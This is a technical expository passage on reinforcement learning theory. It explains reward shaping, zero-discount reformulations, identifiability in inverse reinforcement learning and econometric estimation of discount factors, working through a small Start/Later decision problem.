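Cheng and colleagues use a closely related method that moves part of a guessed future value h into the reward and reduces the discount factor to λγ. They show that their reward and the shaped reward R + γΣP(s'|s,a)h(s') − h(s) differ only by a potential-based term that uses the reduced discount factor, so the two rewards have the same optimal policies for an agent with a discount factor of λγ. They prefer their version because it keeps values within the same range as in the original problem, whereas subtracting h(s) can change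 the scale of the values.

### Imperfect potentials and shorter horizons

Using V* as the potential requires the designer to have solved the problem already. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, call this circular when there is only one task to solve. A designer is more likely to have a guess at V*, and the practical question is how much a reasonable guess can shorten the agent's horizon.

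Let e(s) be the error in the guess, so that Φ(s) = V*(s) + e(s). The expected shaped reward is then

A*(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) e(s') − e(s)

This is A* with a further shaping term, in which the error acts as the potential. If the agent's discount factor is δ, the error terms along an endless path add up to

−e(s₀) + (γ − δ)[e(s₁) + δe(s₂) + δ²e(s₃) + …]

The agent can't influence the first term. The rest has a weight of γ − δ, so it vanishes if the agent keeps the original discount factor and matters more as δ falls. With δ = 0, the rest reduces to γe(s₁), the discounted error in the value of the next state.

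A small error can still lose the agent a large reward, because the agent may repeat the same mistake. Suppose the guess for Later is 3.4 instead of 3 and every other value is correct. Wait then has a shaped reward of 0.9 × 3.4 − 3.4 = −0.34, and Collect has 3 − 3.4 = −0.4. An agent with δ = 0 therefore waits forever and never gets the reward of 3. If δ is above 0.15, the discounted sum of shaped rewards from waiting forever is below −0.4, so the agent collects. Guessing too low does less damage here, because the greedy agent in Start prefers Take only if the guess for Later is below 1.11.

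Sun, Bagnell and Boots, in *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, prove that in some problems a greedy agent whose potential is off by ε cannot avoid losing an amount on the order of γε/(1 − γ), which is 9ε when γ is 0.9. The Start/Later problem reaches this figure, because the agent waits forever and loses 3 once the guess for Later is more than 1/3 too high.

Their remedy is to plan k steps ahead instead of one, using the guess only for what comes afterwards. They bound the loss by an amount on the order of

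γᵏε/(1 − γᵏ)

With γ = 0.9, this expression is about 1.4ε for k = 5 and 0.5ε for k = 10. In the example, an agent that looks two steps ahead from Later compares 3 for collecting now with 0.81 × 3.4 = 2.75 for waiting twice, so it collects. Sun and colleagues credit Ng's 2003 dissertation with the related suggestion that a potential close to V* allows a lower discount factor without losing much performance.

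The theorem assumes that one policy is best over k steps from every state, which can fail even in a small problem. With the guess of 3.4 and k = 2, the best plan from Later is to collect immediately, but the best plan from Start is to invest and then wait, because the final step of any plan is as greedy as before. An agent that makes a new plan after each step will still collect when it gets to Later, but it is not following the single policy that the theorem assumes.

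Cheng and colleagues lower the discount factor instead of cutting off the plan, and they separate the resulting loss into two parts. One part, the regret, arises because the agent has not fully solved its easier problem. The other, the bias, arises because the easier problem is not the original one. A smaller λ makes the problem easier to learn from limited data but increases the possible bias. If the guess is within ε of V*, the bias is at most

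(1 − λγ)²ε/(1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.9, the limit is 100ε for λ = 0 and about 30ε for λ = 0.5. These are worst cases, and the formula is not tight. At λ = 1, it gives ε even though the agent solves the original problem and there is no bias.

The bias depends on more than the size of the error. Adding the same number to the guess for every state, including the terminal state, leaves the bias unchanged. In one of Cheng and colleagues' examples, an agent moves along a row of ten cells. The value function of a policy that moves at random is a better guide than that of a short-sighted policy, even though the random policy earns less from the starting cell. The random policy's values rise and fall along the row as V* does, and with this guide the agent finds the best policy even when λ is 0.5 or less.

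Cheng and colleagues also show that it is safer to guess too low than too high, provided the guess is "improvable", meaning that in every state, the best action's reward plus the discounted guess for the next state is at least as large as the guess for the current state. A guess of 3.4 for Later fails this test, since neither action there gives more than 3.06. The value function of any actual policy is improvable. Being improvable isn't enough, though, because a guess of 0 for Later is improvable but makes a greedy agent choose Take in Start. The guess also has to be reasonably high along the route the best policy follows, so any data used to estimate it should cover that route.

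Cheng and colleagues' experiments with simulated robots show that shaping by itself does not shorten the horizon. In a reaching task where the robot received a penalty at every step until it reached the goal, a standard learning algorithm did poorly with the original reward, and also with potential-based shaping at the original discount factor. It learned much faster when they lowered the discount factor as well as adding shaping. Across their tasks, shaping alone led to worse performance than the original reward did, which they attribute partly to the changed scale of the rewards. On a hopping robot, the best λ was about 0.95, far from fully greedy, and performance fell when λ rose above 0.98. The method normally raises λ towards 1 during training, so the agent gradually relies less on the guess.

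A potential can also make a problem easier without being close to V*. Cooke, Klyne and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Computationally Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Reward Shaping*, looked for the potential that minimizes a bound on how far ahead an algorithm has to plan. Their answer is halfway between V* and the value of taking the best first action and then acting randomly. On a 5 × 5 grid, averaged over 500 training runs, an agent with this potential reached the best return sooner than one with the original reward. The experiment is better evidence than the derivation, because the bound includes the logarithm of a quantity that their potential makes negative. But they had to calculate V* before running the experiment.

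Adamczyk and colleagues avoid the circularity by using the agent's current estimate of V*, multiplied by a number η (eta), as the potential, which therefore changes as the agent learns. They prove that the process converges if η is between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), and that the final potential is then η/(1 + η) times V*. For γ = 0.9, η can be at most about 0.05, so the final potential is at most about 5% of V*. In tests on 40 Atari games, the method sped up learning, and the best overall results came with η around 2, which is outside the proven range for every γ. However, the agent still does most of its own long-run calculation, and the result doesn't justify lowering its discount factor to 0.

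### Shaping as a choice of starting values

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, gives another way to see what a potential contributes. A Q-learning agent has to start with some numbers in its table of action values. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action it took part of the way towards

reward + γ × (highest estimate in the next state)

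Wiewiora compares two such agents. One receives potential-based shaping rewards. The other receives only the original rewards but starts with Φ(s) added to each of its estimates for state s. If both have the same experiences, their estimates change by the same amounts at every step.

The proof is by induction. Suppose that the two tables have changed equally so far, so the second agent's estimates are still higher by Φ(s) in every state s. When the agents move from s to s', the second agent's higher estimate for s' raises its target by γΦ(s'), while its current estimate is higher by Φ(s). Its correction therefore includes an extra γΦ(s') − Φ(s). The first agent receives the same amount as its shaping reward, so the two tables again change equally. Because the tables differ by the same amount for every action in a state, the agents also choose actions with the same probabilities, as long as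 their choices depend only on differences between estimates, as they do in greedy choice and the most common exploration methods.

In the Start/Later problem with Φ = V*, suppose that the shaped agent starts with estimates of 0 and that both agents replace their old estimates completely at each update. After trying every action once, they have the following estimates:

| Action | Shaped agent: before | After | Agent started at V*: before | After |
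|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take | 0 | −1.7 | 2.7 | 1 |
| Invest | 0 | 0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Collect | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Wait | 0 | −0.3 | 3 | 2.7 |

One agent has learned A* and the other Q*, each after trying every action once. Neither had to discover the value of Later by collecting the reward of 3 and passing the information back to Start, because that value was already in the potential or in the starting table.

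The comparison also shows that a badly chosen potential can slow an agent's search for a goal, just as bad starting values can, even though the optimal policies don't change. Wiewiora points out that starting values strongly affect how quickly an agent finds a goal. In environments without randomness, search time grows polynomially with the number of states and actions when the starting values are too high, but it can grow exponentially when they are too low.

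Wiewiora's equivalence holds only when the agent uses the same discount factor as the shaping term. If both agents' discount factors drop to 0 but the shaping term keeps γ = 0.9, the shaped agent still learns A* and chooses Invest. The agent initialized with V* moves its estimates towards the original rewards alone. After it tries each action once, estimates of 1 for Take and 0 for Invest have replaced its initial values, so it chooses Take.

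Lowering the discount factor therefore changes the role of the potential. With the original γ, the potential is only an initial guess, which enough experience will correct. If the guess for Later is 3.4, a Q-learning agent that keeps trying every action still eventually learns to collect. With a discount factor of 0, the same guess is part of what the agent maximizes. The agent waits in Later no matter how much experience it has, because waiting is better under its rewards.

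## Explaining observed behavior with a zero discount factor

Using Q* as the reward and shaping with V* both start from a known problem, and the designer has to calculate or guess its values. A third construction starts from behavior alone. For any policy, there is a reward that makes it optimal for an agent with a discount factor of 0.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's reward function from its actions. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem to 1964, when Rudolf Kalman asked whether an optimal control policy reveals the costs it minimizes. Economists took up similar questions in the 1970s. Ng and Russell (2000) gave an early and influential treatment in machine learning in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. A given policy is optimal for a great many reward functions, and they set out to characterize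 all of them.

### Rewards that fit any policy

The simplest solution is a reward of 0 for everything. Every policy then has a return of 0, so every policy is optimal, including the observed one.

A more specific solution gives a reward of 1 for each action the policy takes and 0 for every other action. Suppose an agent in the Start/Later problem invests and then waits forever, never collecting. If Invest and Wait each give 1 while Take and Collect give 0, this behavior is the only optimal policy for an agent with γ = 0.

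With a higher discount factor, this reward can fail in problems that end. Suppose instead that the agent chooses Take in Start but would wait forever if it were in Later. Take gives a single reward of 1 and ends the process, while investing and then waiting forever gives 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 with γ = 0.9, so Take is no longer optimal. A reward of 0 for the policy's own actions and −1 for all others avoids this, because the highest reward in every state is then 0.

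These are special cases of a general recipe. Choose any discount factor γ below 1, any number V(s) for each state (with 0 for terminal states), and any penalty c(s,a) that is 0 for the actions the policy takes and 0 or more for the others. Then set

r(s,a) = V(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s') − c(s,a)

This is the earlier formula for turning a table of action scores into rewards, with V(s) − c(s,a) as the scores, so these scores are the optimal action values for r. The policy is optimal because its actions have the highest score in each state, V(s). If every action it doesn't take has a positive penalty, it is the only optimal policy.

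The recipe can also produce every reward that fits. If a policy is optimal in every state for some reward and discount factor, setting V = V* and c = V* − Q* recovers that reward. In the Start/Later problem, the recipe produces Q*, A* and the original rewards from the same penalties, using different choices of γ and V.

The freedom to choose γ means that an observer can't separate impatience from other motives. Suppose an agent chooses Take in Start and would choose Collect in Later. One explanation is that it has the original rewards and γ = 0. Another is that γ is 0.9 and the agent dislikes investing. Setting V(Start) = 1, V(Later) = 3 and a penalty of 0.3 for both Invest and Wait gives the following rewards:

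| Explanation | Take | Invest | Collect | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient agent, γ = 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Patient agent, γ = 0.9 | 1 | −2 | 3 | 0 |

For the patient agent, investing is worth −2 + 0.9 × 3 = 0.7, which is less than 1. Both agents make the same choice in every state.

### What a policy leaves out

This construction needs much less information than the other two because an observer only has to know which actions the policy takes, not each action's long-run value.

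The resulting reward is also less informative. For the policy that invests and then collects, the three constructions give:

| Action | Q* | A* | Reward from the policy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take | 1 | −1.7 | 0 |
| Invest | 2.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Collect | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Wait | 2.7 | −0.3 | 0 |

Both Q* and A* show that choosing Take loses 1.7 while waiting once loses 0.3. The reward in the last column penalizes the two mistakes equally. Penalties of 0.001 for Take and 1,000 for Wait would fit the policy just as well, since a policy shows which actions the agent prefers but not by how much.

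Restricting the form of the reward can rule out some explanations. Many papers on inverse reinforcement learning, including Ng and Russell's, consider rewards that depend only on the state. Oh shows in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a policy is then optimal exactly when its action leads to at least as high an expected value at the next step as any other action. In the Start/Later problem, no such reward makes investing and then collecting better than the alternatives, whatever the discount factor, because Later would have to be worth both more and less than the terminal state. Rewards based only on the next state fail for the same reason.

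Even when useful solutions exist, the observer has to choose among them. Ng and Russell's method selects the reward under which the observed policy beats the others by the widest margin. This rule is sensible, but it comes from the observer, since nothing in the behavior shows that the agent's real margins are wide.

### Agents that choose with some randomness

People do not always choose the same way in the same situation, and their inconsistency can provide information about the size of a mistake. Cao and colleagues study agents that choose each action with a probability proportional to

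exp(Q(s,a)/λ)

The number λ (lambda), which is unrelated to Cheng and colleagues' λ, sets how random the choices are. A bad action is less likely than a good one but never impossible. Choosing this way is optimal if the agent receives a bonus for keeping its choices varied, and the value function V then includes that bonus.

In this model, λ log π(a|s) equals Q(s,a) − V(s), so choice frequencies determine how far apart the actions are. But they still don't determine the reward. Cao and colleagues prove that for any policy that gives every action a positive probability, any discount factor from 0 up to but not including 1, and any function v of the state, exactly one reward makes the policy optimal and v its value function:

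r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) v(s')

This has the same form as the earlier recipe, with −λ log π(a|s) in place of the penalty. The observer can no longer choose the penalty but can still choose v and γ. Cao and colleagues also explain the result by counting. With n states and k actions in each, there are nk unknown rewards. The probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the policy contains only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves one free number per state.

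Setting γ and v to 0 leaves r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s), so the logarithm of the policy is a reward that explains the policy. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses this reward as a particularly simple representative of the rewards that fit. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, calls it a "trivial estimator" because it fits the observed behavior perfectly whatever the agent was trying to do.

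Researchers sometimes adopt the zero-discount explanation unintentionally. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a popular family of methods, assumes that the probability of a whole sequence of steps grows exponentially with its total reward. Cao and colleagues compare this assumption with their own formula and find that it amounts to treating the value function as constant. They write that many methods make "the tacit assumption that the demonstrator agent is myopic".

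The information about mistakes is also only as reliable as the model of randomness. Under this model, an agent that avoids an action out of habit looks the same as one that expects a large loss from it. If the agent never takes the action, log π is minus infinity, so the model cannot assign the action a finite reward.

### The discount factor in econometrics

Economists faced the same problem earlier, when estimating how patient people and firms are. Their dynamic discrete choice models describe decisions such as when to retire, whether to stay in school or when to replace a machine. An agent observes the state, chooses from a short list of actions and receives a reward, which economists call utility. Each action's reward includes a random shock that the agent sees but the researcher doesn't. In the most common version, the logit model, the distribution of the shocks gives the same choice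 probabilities as Cao and colleagues' model with λ = 1.

The logit model has three equations:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s')

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a)

π(a|s) = exp Q(s,a) / Σ exp Q(s,b)

The second equation sums over all actions a, and the third sums over all actions b. V(s) is slightly higher than the largest Q(s,a) because the agent expects to benefit from favorable shocks.

Now define a new reward that absorbs the discounted future:

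new reward = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s'), new γ = 0

The new Q(s,a) is the new reward, which equals the old Q(s,a). The choice probabilities depend only on Q, so they are the same in both models. No amount of data on these choices can show whether the agent is patient.

Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, credit Charles Manski with proving in 1993 that every dynamic model of this kind is observationally equivalent to a static one with a discount factor of 0. The usual citation for the general result is Lemma 3.3 of John Rust's 1994 survey. Rust (2003), in *Inverse Problems and Nonparametric Identification of Dynamic Structural Models*, restates a related theorem from that survey. For a fixed discount factor γ, any reward that fits the observed choices still fits them after adding k(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) k(s'), where k is any function of the state.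 This is potential-based shaping with −k as the potential.

Magnac and Thesmar's Proposition 2 shows what a researcher has to fix to identify the rewards in a two-period model: the discount factor, the distribution of the shocks, and the value of one reference action in each state, both now and in the next period. Once these are fixed, exactly one set of rewards for the other actions fits the data. This is true however the researcher fixes them, so the researcher can't use the data to choose among the possibilities.

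The Start/Later problem shows what this means for an estimate. Suppose that researchers watch many agents and find that they invest six times out of seven and collect nine times out of ten. Suppose also that the researchers know that Take pays 1 and Collect pays 3. The equations then give V(Later) = 3 − log 0.9 = 3.105. They also give Q(Start, Invest) = 1 + log 6 = 2.79 and Q(Later, Wait) = 3 − log 9 = 0.80. Subtracting γ × 3.105 from these values gives the rewards for Invest and Wait:

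| Assumed γ | Take | Invest | Collect | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.79 | 3 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.24 | 3 | −0.75 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.00 | 3 | −1.99 |

Every row predicts the observed frequencies exactly. In the first row, agents invest because they enjoy it, while in the last they get nothing from investing itself and do it for later rewards.

Recent work has mostly extended these results. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents the econometric and machine learning versions as a single theorem, in which behavior identifies the reward only up to a potential that depends on the state. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a corresponding result for much more general state and action spaces, including continuous ones. In that setting, the reward can also change freely on any set of state-action pairs that has probability zero.

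A common response is to assume some of the rewards. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) assumes that the reward for one "anchor" action in each state is known. Given the discount factor, this determines all the other rewards. Any anchor values will do if the aim is only to find some reward that fits the policy, but the discount factor is still an assumption. According to Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2025), in *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function*, most empirical studies set it between 0.9 and 0.99 a year. Several recent studies estimate it instead and report values below 0.9.

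### What can reveal the discount factor

To estimate patience, researchers need something that changes the agent's future without changing its immediate reward. If the agent then chooses differently, it must care about the future. An exclusion restriction is the assumption that the immediate reward stays the same.

In *Identifying the discount factor in dynamic discrete choice models*, Abbring and Daljord (2020) describe an example from Medicare Part D, the US insurance program for prescription drugs. Patients in the data paid 25% of their drug costs while their total for the year was between $275 and $2,510, and then 100% until it reached $5,726. A patient with γ = 0 would cut back only after passing $2,510, while a forward-looking patient close to that threshold late in the year would cut back before reaching it. The exclusion restriction is that a given purchase has the same immediate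 reward at two different spending levels below the threshold.

A folded reward can still reproduce the forward-looking patient's choices, but only if it makes the same drug, at the same price, less rewarding as the patient approaches $2,510. The exclusion restriction rules this out by assumption, though the choices alone are consistent with either explanation.

Abbring and Daljord show how such an assumption leads to an equation for γ. Choose a reference action, written 0, and set its reward to 0 in every state. In the logit model, the probability of the reference action then determines the value of each state for any candidate γ:

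V(s) = −log π(0|s) + γ Σ P(s'|s,0) V(s')

Next, let G(s,a) be the expected value of the next state after action a, minus its expected value after the reference action. The log odds of choosing a over the reference action are

log[π(a|s)/π(0|s)] = r(s,a) + γG(s,a)

If the exclusion restriction is that action a has the same reward in states s₁ and s₂, subtracting the equation for s₂ from the one for s₁ removes the reward:

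difference in log odds = γ × [G(s₁,a) − G(s₂,a)]

This is their moment condition, and γ is its only unknown. The left-hand side measures how much the agent's choices respond to the change of state. The right-hand side is the weight the agent gives to the next period, multiplied by the difference the change makes to that period. The data can now refute a discount factor of 0, because a factor of 0 implies no response.

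The equation can have more than one solution because G also depends on γ. One of Abbring and Daljord's examples has three states and two actions, and the agent chooses the first action 50% of the time in one state and 49% in another, a difference of 0.04 in log odds. Discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 both fit, because the bracket is about 0.12 at the first and about 0.04 at the second. The small response could therefore come from heavy discounting or from a small difference in future value.

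However, the number of solutions is limited. The difference between the two sides of the equation is a power series in γ that converges whenever γ is below 1. Unless it is zero everywhere, its zeros are isolated, so only finitely many lie below any limit short of 1, such as 0.99. Hao and colleagues cite a later, tighter result by Abbring and coauthors, which shows that there are never more solutions than states.

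In some problems, the equation has only one solution. Rust's best-known study examines how Harold Zurcher, who managed a fleet of buses, decided when to replace their engines. Replacing an engine resets its mileage to zero, so what happens afterwards does not depend on how far the bus had gone. With replacement as the reference action, the bracket does not depend on γ, and the equation has a single solution as long as the bracket isn't zero. But Abbring and Daljord doubt the exclusion restriction here, since it requires that running a bus costs the same at two different mileages.

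The Start/Later problem also has a single solution because Take and Collect both end the process. If the researchers know that Invest has no immediate reward, then 2.79 − 3.105γ must equal 0, so γ is 0.90. The row with γ = 0 requires a reward of 2.79 for Invest, which contradicts what they know.

Magnac and Thesmar had proposed an exclusion restriction that always gives a linear equation, which has at most one solution when the response to γ is not zero. But it requires two states to have the same "current value", which compares taking action a and then the reference action with taking the reference action twice, with optimal choices afterward in both cases. Abbring and Daljord object that it is hard to think of a real situation where this holds. They also object that applied papers often cite the result to support the simpler assumption about immediate rewards, for which the result doesn't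 guarantee a single solution.

Hao and colleagues narrow the answer further with assumptions about the general shape of the reward function, such as that profits rise with demand or that each additional unit adds less than the one before. These assumptions are often easier to defend than an exact equality between two rewards, and together they can reduce the candidates to a few values or to one. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) considers people who apply an extra discount to all future rewards, on top of the usual discount for each period of delay. This adds a second unknown, so the method uses two exclusion restrictions to obtain two equations.

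Komarova, Sanches and colleagues (2018) instead assume a particular formula for the reward. Abbring and Daljord note that this can identify γ without an exclusion restriction, but that such results rely on knowing the distribution of the random shocks. If that distribution could be almost anything, the data would again be consistent with every discount factor from 0 to 1.

It also helps to observe two groups of agents that have the same rewards but different discount factors. Suppose a second group in the Start/Later problem has γ = 0. In the logit model, their log odds of investing are 0 − 1 = −1, so they invest about 27% of the time. The patient agents' log odds are log 6 = 1.79. The gap of 2.79 comes entirely from the discounted value of Later, so the undiscounted value is 2.79/0.9 = 3.10. Cao and colleagues prove that behavior observed under two known discount factors, or two sets of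 transition probabilities, determines the reward up to a constant if the two differ in a suitable way. In this example, the rewards in Start could still all shift by the same arbitrary amount, since no agent ever returns there. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2024 result showing that the behavior of experts with different planning horizons reveals the discount factors as well as the rewards.

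### Splitting behavior into a planner and a reward

So far, the observer has known how the agent turns rewards into actions, apart from its discount factor. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is any rule that maps a reward function to a policy. The planner includes all the person's foresight, biases and mistakes. The observer knows the complete policy and has to work out which planner and reward function produced it.

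Without further assumptions, a person's reward function can't be inferred from their behavior. Any reward function is compatible with the observed policy, because the planner could ignore the reward and always produce that policy. Watching the person in more environments doesn't necessarily help, because the planner could ignore the reward in those too. Whatever someone did on the person's behalf, there would be some reward function for which their regret, the return they lose compared with the best policy, was at least half of the worst possible.

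Armstrong and Mindermann give three "degenerate" explanations that fit any policy:

- a planner that always produces the policy, with a reward of 0 for everything;
- a greedy planner, which maximizes the immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for the policy's own actions and 0 for all others;
- a planner that minimizes the immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for the policy's own actions and 0 for all others.

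The greedy planner is an agent with γ = 0, so this pair is the same as the zero-discount explanation. It implies that the person never makes a mistake. For example, it implies that someone who lost a chess game by overlooking a threat played perfectly, because they were rewarded for each move they made.

The greedy explanation is always close to the simplest possible, so a preference for simpler explanations does not rule it out as contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity as Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. Running any planner on a reward that together fit the policy generates that policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. Turning a program for the policy into the greedy explanation takes only a few more lines, which run the policy and return 1 if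 its choice matches the action in question.

The natural explanation of a perfect chess player's moves combines a reward for winning with a planner that searches every line of play, and both are short programs. The greedy explanation instead gives a reward of 1 for the best move in every position. Its reward program can search every line of play itself to find that move, so it doesn't need an astronomically long table. This moves the calculation from the planner to the reward and adds only a few lines of code. The natural explanation is probably still a little shorter in this case, but not by enough to decide between the two.

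Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the argument fails in some programming languages, since a language could have a one-character command for the true explanation and require enormous programs for all the others. They assume a "reasonable" language, in which simple operations like picking the largest number have short programs. This assumption seems mild, because a language that violated it would already have to favor the true explanation.

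Another possible reply is that the greedy explanation wastes time, because the planner has to rerun the whole policy for each action it compares. This hardly matters if the measure of complexity adds the logarithm of the running time, since ten times as much work adds only log 10. If the measure adds the running time itself, the increase can be large. Armstrong and Mindermann avoid this increase by letting the planner read the reward's program, find the policy inside and run it once. That is a less convincing explanation of a person, but the planner that ignores its reward doesn't need the repeated runs at all.

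The weakest step is the claim that the true explanation is much more complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a conjecture and support it with examples. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner has to specify the size of every such bias. But the policy already reflects these biases, so the claim depends on how much extra information is needed to identify which parts of the behavior are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a lot is needed, because people's judgments of what is rational vary between cultures and individuals, and even with the order of the questions.

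If the conjecture is wrong, simplicity might not favor the degenerate explanations, but it still wouldn't identify the true one. Reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner reverse it back gives an explanation of almost the same length, in which the person wants the opposite of what they actually want.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They also suggest looking at how a person reaches a decision. In their example, Alice calls a bet in a poker game against Bob, and the call is the same whether she wants to win money or wants Bob to win and be flattered. If she estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are good, she seems to want the money, but if she estimates them from Bob's confident manner and calls when they are bad, she seems to want to lose. The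 observer must still know which part of her decision procedure represents the chance of winning.

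## What is preserved in a fixed environment: best actions, rankings and losses

Each of the three constructions can give a greedy agent the same best actions as a far-sighted one, as long as the transitions stay the same. But a decision problem also determines how the other policies rank by expected return, the size of each policy's loss (its regret), and which actions, if any, are equally good.

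Four reformulations compare as follows. In the last one, the designer knows only a single optimal policy and rewards its actions.

| New reward and discount factor | Optimal policies | Ranking of all policies | Size of losses | Ties between best actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q*, γ = 0 | Same, if the agent must choose well in every state | Lost | Right for a single mistake, wrong for repeated ones | Kept |
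| A*, γ = 0 | Same, if the agent must choose well in every state | Lost | Right for a single mistake, wrong for repeated ones | Kept |
| A*, original γ | Same | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| 1 for the known policy's actions, γ = 0 | Only the known policy, if the agent must choose well in every state | Lost | Lost | Can be lost |

The last reward can fail to preserve ties between best actions because one policy may not use all of them. For example, when the original γ is 1/3, Take and Invest tie in Start. A designer who knows only a policy that chooses Take would give a reward of 1 for Take and 0 for Invest, so Invest would no longer be a best action. The tie remains if the known policy sometimes chooses each action and the designer rewards both.

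### Why the ranking changes

The Start/Later problem has four policies without randomness, one for each pair of actions. Their returns from Start are:

| Action in Start, action in Later | Original return | Q*, γ = 0 | A*, γ = 0 | A*, γ = 0.9 | 1 for optimal actions, γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invest, Collect | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Take, Collect | 1 | 1 | −1.7 | −1.7 | 0 |
| Take, Wait | 1 | 1 | −1.7 | −1.7 | 0 |
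| Invest, Wait | 0 | 2.7 | 0 | −2.7 | 1 |

In the original problem, taking the 1 is better than investing and then waiting forever, which earns nothing. With Q* as the reward and γ = 0, the order reverses. Waiting forever scores 2.7 and Take scores 1, because the agent receives 2.7 for investing whether or not it ever collects. With A* as the reward and γ = 0.9, waiting forever scores −2.7 and Take scores −1.7, so Take is better by 1, as in the original problem.

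No other reward would fix the ranking at γ = 0, because the return from Start then depends only on the action taken there. Investing and then collecting must therefore have the same return as investing and then waiting, although their original returns are 2.7 and 0. The equivalence therefore requires greedy choice in every state the agent reaches.

Starting the process in different states helps to identify the best policy but doesn't correct the ranking of the others. Suppose the process starts in Start half the time and in Later half the time. With Q* and γ = 0, investing and collecting has the highest average score, 2.85. Investing and waiting comes second with 2.7, ahead of the two policies that choose Take, which score 2 and 1.85, even though it has the lowest original return of the four.

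The ranking of policies matters when an agent can't find or carry out the best one. Skalse and colleagues note that reinforcement learning algorithms often aren't guaranteed to find a global optimum, and suggest it may be prudent to preserve the whole ranking. Suppose a fault makes the agent wait whenever it is in Later. Its best remaining choice in Start is Take, for a return of 1. With Q* as the reward, it still chooses Invest, because the reward of 2.7 for Invest is calculated as if the agent will go on to collect.

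With A* as the reward, the best policy is the same for any discount factor the agent uses, but the ranking of the other policies can change. With a discount factor of δ, investing and then waiting forever has a return of −0.3δ/(1 − δ), which is below Take's return of −1.7 only if δ is above 0.85. If the agent's discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.8, its optimal policy therefore stays the same, but it wrongly ranks investing and then waiting forever above Take.

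### Regret as a sum of one-step losses

Adding up the rewards in A* along any policy's path gives the size of that policy's loss. This follows from the performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford (2002) used in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* to analyze algorithms that improve a policy in small steps.

The lemma compares any two policies, π and μ. Let V^μ be the value function of μ, and let A^μ(s,a) be the gain from taking a in state s and then following μ, compared with following μ from the start. If an agent follows π from s₀, then

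V^π(s₀) − V^μ(s₀) = E[A^μ(s₀,a₀) + γA^μ(s₁,a₁) + γ²A^μ(s₂,a₂) + …]

The short proof in *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) starts from the definition of the advantage. At step t, its expected value is the expected value of

r_t + γV^μ(s_{t+1}) − V^μ(s_t)

Multiplying the rewards by γᵗ and adding them over all steps gives V^π(s₀). If γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, the values of μ all cancel except for −V^μ(s₀), as the potentials do in shaping.

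Now let μ be an optimal policy. Define the shortfall of an action as V*(s) − Q*(s,a), which is −A*(s,a). The lemma becomes

regret of π from s₀ = E[shortfall₀ + γ × shortfall₁ + γ² × shortfall₂ + …]

A policy's regret is therefore the discounted sum of the shortfalls along its path. Choosing Take has a single shortfall of 1.7, which matches the difference between the optimal return of 2.7 and Take's return of 1. Investing and then waiting forever has a shortfall of 0 in Start and 0.3 at every later step. The discounted total is 0.3 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 2.7, so this policy loses the entire optimal return.

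The lemma also covers randomized policies. Suppose the agent in Later waits or collects with equal probability. Each visit has an expected shortfall of 0.15, and half the visits lead to another. The regret from Later is 0.15/(1 − 0.45) = 0.27, so the policy's value there is 2.73 instead of 3.

No shortfall is negative, so minimizing each one separately also minimizes their sum. But an objective with γ = 0 includes only the first term of that sum, so it never overstates the regret from a state but can miss all of it. In the example, investing and waiting has a regret of 2.7 and a first term of 0.

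Advantages over a policy that isn't optimal don't have this property. Let μ choose Take in Start and Wait in Later, so that Start has value 1 and Later has value 0 under μ. Relative to μ, Invest has an advantage of 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1, and Collect has an advantage of 3. An agent that receives these advantages as rewards and keeps γ = 0.9 gets −1 + 0.9 × 3 = 1.7 for investing and collecting, compared with 0 for Take, so it correctly chooses Invest. An agent with γ = 0 compares only the −1 for Invest with the 0 for Take, so it chooses Take.

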